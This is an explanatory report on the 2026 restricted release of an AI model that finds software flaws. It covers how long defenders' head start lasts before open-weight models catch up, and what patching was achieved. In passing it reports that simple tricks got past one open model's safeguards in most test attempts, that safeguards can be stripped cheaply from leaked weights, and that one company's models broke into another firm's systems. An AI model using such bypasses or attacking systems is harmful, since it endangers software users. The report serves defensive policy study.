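# Exclusive-access windows: hardening society before new AI capabilities spread

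## What is an exclusive-access window?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to attack, that let an outsider crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic did not release the model publicly. It first gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

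The months after such a decision are an exclusive-access window, a period in which defenders can use, or prepare for, an AI capability that attackers cannot yet use freely. The window closes through diffusion, the spread of the capability to more actors. This can happen when a rival builds an equal model, someone publishes one, or a thief copies the original. Most writing on the subject concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons, because in both fields the knowledge that helps a defender also helps an attacker.

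A trained AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. While the file stays on the developer's servers, outsiders can use the model only through the developer, who can filter its answers, close accounts and train it to refuse requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without any of these safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, run and alter, and cannot undo the release.

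A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker crash it, take control of it or read private data. A patch corrects the flaw, but protects a machine only once the owner has installed it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists. People who find flaws in good faith usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the software's maker privately and publish only after a fix or a set time. Anthropic did this with the OpenBSD flaw. For many flaws that still had no fix in April, it published a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of the written details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but it lets anyone check later that Anthropic had them when it published the hash.

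### Why delay can work where denial fails

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer". She shares most premises with the people she argues against. Models are getting better at programming and scientific research, which could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. Some people will try, and present defences would not reliably stop them. But Toner rejects, on grounds of cost, the conclusion many draw from these premises, that governments must keep dangerous models out of most hands indefinitely.

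Training the best model in the world takes more computing power and money every year, but matching a level of ability that somebody has already reached quickly gets cheaper, because training methods and chips both improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Training it cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. At that rate, an ability that costs $100 million to reach today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. Mosaic's figure is one vendor's claim about one model, so the exact rate deserves little weight, but the downward trend is much more certain. The paper also cites an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3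 had needed.

Toner uses the two cost curves to distinguish two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns whatever systems are most advanced at a given moment. Few organisations can build those, and their computing clusters are huge, so a government can hope to monitor them. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through an attack on the power grid. More people can reach that level each year. Misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability problem. Toner argues, for example, that export controls may well limit who can assemble hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but are useless against a person with eight of them in a basement.

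She asks the reader to imagine that nuclear technology had developed in the same way, with a small bomb needing less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching a handful of enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspection would become both more intrusive and less effective.

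This argument rules out permanent denial but not temporary denial. When a few laboratories have a capability that everyone will have later, society has advance notice and can use the interval to prepare. Toner names two ways to lengthen that interval. The first is earlier forecasting. She says the window opens when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, which may be before any finished model can do it, so better forecasts open it sooner. Her example is the uplift trial, an experiment in which developers measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. In 2025 OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, and Toner took this as a sign that the window for that capability was already open. The second way is to delay the window's close for a limited time, with developers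 keeping their newest models private and open-weight equivalents following months or years later. She accepts the term nonproliferation for this, as long as nobody expects it to last.

### The case for nonproliferation

Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They propose that states deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage. Because such threats do little against terrorists, they also recommend three ways to deny terrorists access to dangerous AI capabilities. Compute security means knowing where every advanced chip is, through licences, inspections and chips that report their location and lock themselves if moved without permission. Information security means guarding the model's weights.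 AI security means safeguards inside and around the model, together with identity checks that let a genuine virologist get help that a stranger cannot.

The best argument from Hendrycks and colleagues is that no later policy can undo the release of a model that can help build a biological weapon. Once a developer or a leaker has published the model's weights, every hostile group can get the model. They therefore consider public release potentially a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, since terrorists are much more likely than states to use such a weapon. They want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist. They do not try to secure AI laboratories against the most capable states, which they think could take years and drive away foreign researchers on whom American companies depend.

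Hendrycks and colleagues base their claim that governments can enforce this on chips, which are physical objects, hard to make and possible to count. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard tests. Toner's point about cost is directly relevant to that figure. The correlation explains why the best models need the most chips, but it gives no reason to think that the number of chips needed for a particular ability will stay the same. A regime against misuse depends on that number staying the same.

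Other critics dispute the nuclear comparison itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* lists what nuclear nonproliferation has required: a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. Even with all this, enforcement was only somewhat feasible, and only because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, a true physical bottleneck. The AI Frontiers commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that the analogy inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

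The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to hold dangerous capabilities back indefinitely. But in the expert version of their paper, they grant that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and value it partly because it gives governments time to toughen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner reports that when she presses advocates of nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two. The two camps still disagree about how much surveillance of chips and people a delay would justify, and whether the main effort should go into the delay or into the preparations. Toner has the stronger argument on the second question, because if a given capability does keep getting cheaper, a delay without preparations only postpones the attack.

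### Reducing harm once a capability has spread

Toner offers her list of preparations as a sketch, saying that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. A year earlier, Bernardi and colleagues had worked out a more systematic way to find such measures. They break the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it diffuses, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider impact. Most AI policy acts on the first two steps. Adaptation, as they define it, reduces the damage expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. They compare it to building for a warmer climate, which is a separate task from cutting emissions.

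Bernardi and colleagues' running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The firm can make the attempt harder by keeping employees' names and addresses out of public view (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each time with a colleague's approval (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign buyer of the stolen files cannot trust them (remedy). These steps work without anyone knowing which model the criminal used or where it came from, so they keep working after a window has closed. The scheme is meant to help people think of measures and does not rank them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly sorts resilience measures by whether they reduce a shock beforehand, keep vital functions going during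 it or make society less vulnerable to the next.

A different line of work starts from who gets the new model. In a May 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Shaun Ee, Jam Kraprayoon and their co-authors coined the term "differential access" for shaping access to AI with advanced hacking skills so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. They described policies ranging from promoting weaker tools to everybody, through controlled distribution, to restricting the most dangerous models to a few selected defenders. One of their schemes was a small trusted coalition of AI developers and firms central to the software supply chain. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) notes that their examples included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which became partners in Anthropic's project eleven months later.

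Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that while a model stays restricted, the public goes without its benefits, outsiders have trouble checking the developer's claims about it, and organisations divide into those with access and those without. They also warn that the time gained does not itself protect society. China kept Covid-19 out for two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and many elderly people did not take them. When China lifted its restrictions, a devastating wave of deaths followed.

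### Three uses of the time

Defenders can run the new model themselves, as Anthropic's partners did when they searched their own code for flaws. In biology, the equivalent would be AI-assisted disease monitoring. This work cannot begin until the defender has access to the model. Some people conclude that staying ahead is all that matters, because defenders who always have a better model than attackers can use it to beat every attack. In a footnote, Toner says this is true to some extent in some cases. However, a hospital or a water company gains nothing from even the best model until someone turns it into a tool the staff can use.

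Much preparation needs no AI. Governments can warn power grid operators and help them rework their security, plan for recovery after a large attack, check orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile masks. They can start all of this based on a forecast, before anyone has trained the model in question, which is why earlier forecasting matters so much to Toner.

Meanwhile, the developer can build safeguards that make the capability harder for attackers to use after a wider release. In April 2026 Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering anything as capable as Mythos Preview to the public. By October it was offering vetted security professionals three levels of access with looser blocking. These safeguards lengthen the window, but they don't protect against a rival's model or a stolen copy. Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams with a model's weights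 can often strip its safeguards cheaply, and that the weights of Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after the company began sharing them with researchers on request.

Toner does not promise that any of this will be enough. If progress is so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and perhaps AI systems that escape human control, she does not "particularly like our chances". She leaves loss of control out of her argument because societies have long practice in adapting to the misuse of new tools but none in dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Defenders could also run out of time against a single threat. Critical infrastructure may prove too hard to overhaul in time, or someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, leaving hardly any window at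 all. In 2025 she wrote that it often takes only a couple of years for a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a gaming chip in a laptop. Attackers need not wait until a model can run on a laptop. By June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon estimated that open-weight models usually trailed the best private ones by about eight months.

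## How long does a window last, and what ends it?

Eight months is one of several estimates, which range from three to ten months. Most measure how long after a closed model's release an open-weight model is released that does equally well on the same tests. This lag is a reasonable first guess at the length of a window, since attackers can get a model once its weights are public.

### Measuring the lag

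The most detailed measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen suit someone with a technical job but little security experience, and eight normally take an expert with more than ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trailed by five months.

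AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks. In one, The Last Ones, a model that already has a foothold must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI concluded from the two kinds of test that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. Its internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

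The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed about the short tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with Opus 4.6 on cyber, and level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on an overall score that includes software, science and mathematics. That put GLM-5.2 four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall. It was much weaker on the hardest cyber work, which CAISI tested with ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful exploit, or working attack, that it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and Mythos Preview earned 57%.

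The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they report that it scored 32% on ExploitBench but never reached the top level, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The best US models reached that level on about 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and it finished the whole attack in one run out of ten. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular similarly found the model far more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but could confirm no solutions on its hardest set of problems.

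Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months on general ability since January, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. The lag on cyber was longer, at 6 to 7 months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this October figure. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, which falls between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). The best closed models had meanwhile reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

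### Why the figures disagree

The estimates disagree partly because they use different dates. AISI measured the time between model releases. Epoch AI's cyber figure counts back from October, although Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published the weights about two weeks later. GLM-5.3 scores higher than GPT-5.4, which came out on 5 March, so the lag between releases was less than six months. The October figure is therefore not evidence that the lag has grown since July.

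The date from which a window is counted matters more when a developer holds a model back. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview before it gave partners a much stronger one on 7 April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. Counting from that internal version would show how far ahead the developer was, but it would overstate how long outside defenders have with a model, since most of them must wait for a public release.

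How far open models lag also depends on the kind of task, though not always in the same way. AISI found GLM-5.2 further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. CAISI found the same model closer to the frontier on cyber than overall, but Epoch AI's indexes show open-weight models further behind on cyber than in general. Any single figure averages tasks on which open models have nearly caught up with tasks on which they were still far behind in July, such as building the most powerful browser exploits.

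Scores also depend on the software around a model, which gives it the task, runs its commands and returns the results. AISI did not tune its setup to the open-weight models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's run and 24% in the joint tests with AISI on the same benchmark, so a difference of a few points means little.

Evaluators usually let every model read and write up to the same amount of text, but attackers care about money. At advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so seventy runs of V4-Pro would cost less than one of Opus. Retrying helps when a model succeeds occasionally. If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is one in ten, and each run is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success. But real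 companies may notice the failed attempts, whereas AISI's networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Retrying also doesn't help with a step the model can never do. V4-Pro did not get as far in The Last Ones as Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking.

### How quickly others caught up with Mythos Preview

These lags are weak evidence of how fast other developers can copy a sudden jump. AISI made this point in July about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. Epoch AI's review of the Mythos evidence combined about fifteen cyber tests and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If open-weight models had followed that trend 4 to 7 months behind, they would have taken 11 to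 14 months to match Mythos Preview, reaching its level between March and June 2027.

They came close much sooner. At the end of September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. If they are right, the window lasted less than five months, from 7 April until Z.ai published the weights around the end of August.

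Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and other evaluators rate GLM-5.3 somewhat lower. It still scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. In Irregular's tests, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model.

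The gap in scores between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview may matter little to a criminal. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned the fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The window for attacks of this kind had closed by November.

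### Could older models already do the same?

Some security specialists doubt that Anthropic ever had anything exclusive. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the security expert Bruce Schneier called the affair a marketing stunt. If older models could largely do what Mythos Preview did, there was little reason to restrict it.

Epoch AI's review distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit for it, two skills that people in this dispute often confuse. The sceptics have a good case on finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations reported rose steeply after April, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so the increase could come from more searching as well as from a better model. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of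 the flaws Anthropic had showcased. SecureWorld's *Alert* cites tests by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos Preview at targeted bug detection.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that older models were already very good. Curl may also have had few flaws left to find, in which case the result is weak evidence about software that nobody has searched so thoroughly.

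*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog "I've done some things", describes a direct attempt to replicate Mythos Preview's bug finding with other models. The blogger, who suspected that Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview because of its running costs, collected nine bugs it had found and restored each program to its state before the fix. Several models could identify a bug when he showed them where it was and told them what to look for. He then gave each model only the name of the affected file, and GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, each found four of the nine bugs without false alarms. All the models did worse than he had expected.

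This test is too small to settle much, as the blogger says. Most models had one try per bug, while Gemma 4 had extra tries because its software kept crashing. The choice of bugs also favoured the older models, since he included a bug only if Opus could understand it once shown where it was. Even so, the difference between the two conditions is evidence that recognising a flaw somebody has already located is much easier than finding it. AISLE's result therefore doesn't show that small models could have done the original search.

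The evidence on building exploits favours Anthropic. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this skill worried Anthropic most, especially Mythos Preview's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack. Epoch AI found a clear advance, with Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5. It suspects that the model's advantage in finding flaws lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Building exploits helps with both, because a working attack proves the flaw is real.

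So Mythos-level ability to develop exploits was exclusive, but the ability to find bugs was much less so. Defenders outside Anthropic's programme could have found many bugs with models they already had. Attackers could have done this too, but would have needed more skill of their own to turn the bugs into attacks.

### How windows close

Anthropic's lead over other developers shrank within weeks. *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, mentions reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos Preview reached its first partners. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored lower than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench (41% against 57%) but slightly higher on a set of hacking puzzles (71% against 66%).

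This did not give attackers free use of such a model. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 with its outer layer of safeguards switched off, but the public version has that layer on. In June Anthropic released a public model, Fable 5, whose safeguards were so cautious that they sometimes blocked harmless requests. CyberScoop reported that Fable 5's answers on cybersecurity might come from Opus 4.8, which Anthropic rated as generally much less capable than Mythos Preview. A rival's closed model can therefore end one company's monopoly while the window stays open for defenders, as long as both companies' safeguards hold.

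Open release removes that protection permanently. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that attackers gained more from GLM-5.2 than from Mythos, though it is the weaker model, because nobody could watch them use it. He expects an underground market in hosted open-weight models, like the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords. Defenders also benefit from open models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

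Z.ai gave defenders a short window of its own. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts, and Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. Two weeks is long enough to fix some urgent flaws, but far too short for organisations that take months to install updates.

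Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its ability, can bring all these dates forward. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this would explain why Kimi K3 is strong on general tests but weak at exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone copying the public model would collect few examples of that skill.

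If this is right, safeguards on a public model slow the spread of dangerous skills to other developers as well as to ordinary users. But the evidence is circumstantial. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, which left only a few weeks for copying. Kimi K3's developer may also have put less effort into hacking skills. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on cyber than it was overall, so not all Chinese open-weight models share Kimi K3's weakness.

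A window can also close without a new model, if somebody builds better tools around an old one. Saxe expects attackers to develop and trade such tools, but the tools do not always help. In the nine-bug test, no model did better inside a full agent program, which plans and carries out a task over many steps, than with basic tools. A couple did worse, and the agent programs always cost more. If the weights leak, whoever obtains them gets the newest capability at once.

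### What the November 2026 chip rule may change

Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, so their supply of computing power affects how long future windows last. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. Chinese developers have made up part of the difference by renting chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a November 2026 explanation by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

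With releases that far apart, the lag would vary much more than it does now, from perhaps a few months just after a strong open-weight release to well over a year just before the next one. Enforcement of the rule is untested, and developers short of chips would have more reason to rely on distillation. The rule may lengthen the next window, but it cannot recall the weights of GLM-5.3 or stop people from building better tools for it.

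## What did defenders get done in the Claude Mythos window of 2026?

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners, many of which had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks. Besides providing usage credits, Anthropic gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Anyone may read and reuse this software's code, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws had been fixed.

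The report came after 45 days, on 22 May. Anthropic wrote that the model found flaws faster than people could check, report and fix them, so finding flaws no longer limited progress in software security. The report covered Anthropic's search of open-source software and the partners' searches of their own code, and gave much more detailed figures for the open-source search.

### The open-source search

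Anthropic had run Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model found 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the top two of four severity levels. Human specialists, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these 6,202. They judged that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and high or critical.

When the model reported a serious flaw, the code nearly always had a real flaw, but the specialists downgraded about three in ten of the real ones. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 cases and expected the search to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate holds only if the 4,450 unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. If the specialists began with the most convincing cases, the final number will be lower.

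One of the confirmed flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites, making a fake bank site look legitimate to customers. The maintainers had fixed the flaw by the time of the report.

Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers. It counted these separately, so they aren't a subset of the 1,094. Some came from a batch of 1,129 reports that no human had checked, which Anthropic sent because the maintainers had asked for raw results. The model had rated 175 of that batch high or critical. Another 827 confirmed serious flaws were still unreported. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530, or 14%, and 65 of those fixes had a public advisory, which tells users about the flaw.

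### Why each step was slow

Before a report goes out, a specialist reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed description. Anthropic chose this process because poor AI-generated bug reports were already flooding maintainers, and every false alarm wastes their time.

The maintainer then has to design and release a fix. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Under the usual convention, the finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, even if it hasn't been fixed, so a volunteer who receives more reports than he can handle in that time risks having unfixed flaws made public.

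Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Most of the 90-day periods were far from over. Some maintainers had fixed flaws without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic could count those fixes only if it found them itself. The overload was also slowing fixes, and Anthropic called it a genuine problem. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. That is hard to reconcile with 75 fixes out of 530 unless the average covers only flaws that had already been fixed, and so leaves out the slow ones.

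Maintainers dealt with the worst flaws first. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives May totals, across all severity levels, of 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 fixes. Subtracting the serious flaws leaves 22 fixes for 1,066 lesser ones, or about 2%.

### Why companies moved faster

The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, and most had found hundreds each. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

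Several of these companies then released fixes. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Oracle, which makes database software, moved from quarterly to monthly patches, according to The Next Web.

Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, helped to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch, over twenty times the number of known fixes from the open-source search. It used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos Preview. This is only a rough comparison of speed, because Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were or how many companies took part.

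Anthropic attributes this to the companies fixing their own code. An engineer who finds a flaw in his employer's software can fix it without convincing a stranger that it is real, and the employer can pay him to put other work aside. A report of an open-source flaw usually goes from Anthropic to an outside firm and then to a volunteer, who may have a full-time job elsewhere. A stronger model does not speed up those steps unless it also does some of the checking and repair.

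### The programme widens

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the industries that the first group had hardly covered. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes to users. Many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release.

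Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 took about three.

Access next widened late in those three months. From 21 August, companies with Claude Enterprise plans could run their Claude Security scans on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also describes plans to build the model into other firms' security products, whose customers receive lists of flaws or suggested patches but can't instruct the model themselves. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about ten days after the August expansion, so most organisations had hardly any head start with a Mythos-class model.

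On the same day, Anthropic announced the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for organisations that help open-source maintainers. The grants are for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scanning and patching in ways other projects can copy, and redesigning software so that whole classes of attack stop working. Anthropic planned to begin with a few large pilot grants. The fund pays in credits for using Claude, so it can buy a great deal of automated repair work but doesn't directly pay volunteers for their time. The announcement also came too late for the fund to achieve much before the window closed.

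OpenAI also restricted access. It already had a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and on 30 April it limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a website about software security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that by June Anthropic and OpenAI were helping to decide which defenders could use the best tools. Glasswing's totals leave out whatever defenders found through OpenAI's programme, so they understate what all defenders achieved in these months.

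### How many flaws had gone by November?

In October Anthropic published a much larger figure for its partners, at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July. Anthropic's own open-source scans had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had received a high or critical rating by then. The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting the true impact to be "at least five times higher". That multiplier may be too high, because the partners that used the model most may also have been the most likely to answer. The survey figure also counts flaws found, and partners may have left many of them unfixed.

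For open-source software, a public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains makes it possible to follow the fixes as well:

| Open-source flaws, all levels of severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known fixes | 97 | 629 |

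The share of reported flaws with a known fix rose from 6% to 12%. But Anthropic sent reports faster than maintainers could deal with them, so the number of reported flaws without a known fix rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The fixes in this table have been published, but users may not have installed them.

At least about 60% of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May still have no known fix. Anthropic does not say how many of them have been fixed, but it counts 629 fixes across all its reports. Some of those must be for flaws it reported later, so the real share without a fix is probably higher. The 60% figure is approximate because Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes and has since removed duplicates from its counts. In May it could say that most of the 90-day periods had barely begun, but by 20 August they had ended for all of these reports.

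### A harsher count

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a far worse picture. In it, Patrick Garrity compared 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, less than 1%, and called it a staggering failure. He took the 217 from Anthropic's ledger, a public list with one entry for each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the two sets of figures. The 217 are the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, whereas the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Garrity's percentage also counts more than 31,000 suspected flaws as failures, although no outside firm has reviewed them and maintainers have not received most of them. The 12% is a fairer measure of how maintainers are coping, and it is still low. Cornelißen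 adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ended its article with an advertisement for its own products.

Garrity's comparison over time is harder to dismiss. Between early September and 2 November, the ledger gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes. Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, so some fixes may be missing, but that delay is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Over the same two months, the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to about 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic had entered in the ledger twice. A flaw already known to others counts as withdrawn, and the ledger had only 419 withdrawn entries of all kinds. Garrity saw the rise in duplicates as confirming his warning that, while flaws wait, other people find and fix them first, but these definitions point to a different cause.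 Anthropic also found that it had already sent many of the duplicates to maintainers, so some overloaded volunteers had received reports of the same flaw more than once.

### Who checks the reports?

By October Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 suspected flaws it had collected. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes its response, a free service called OSS Scanner. Enrolled projects receive reports directly from the model, without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. These projects avoid weeks of waiting, but their maintainers now have to check the reports themselves.

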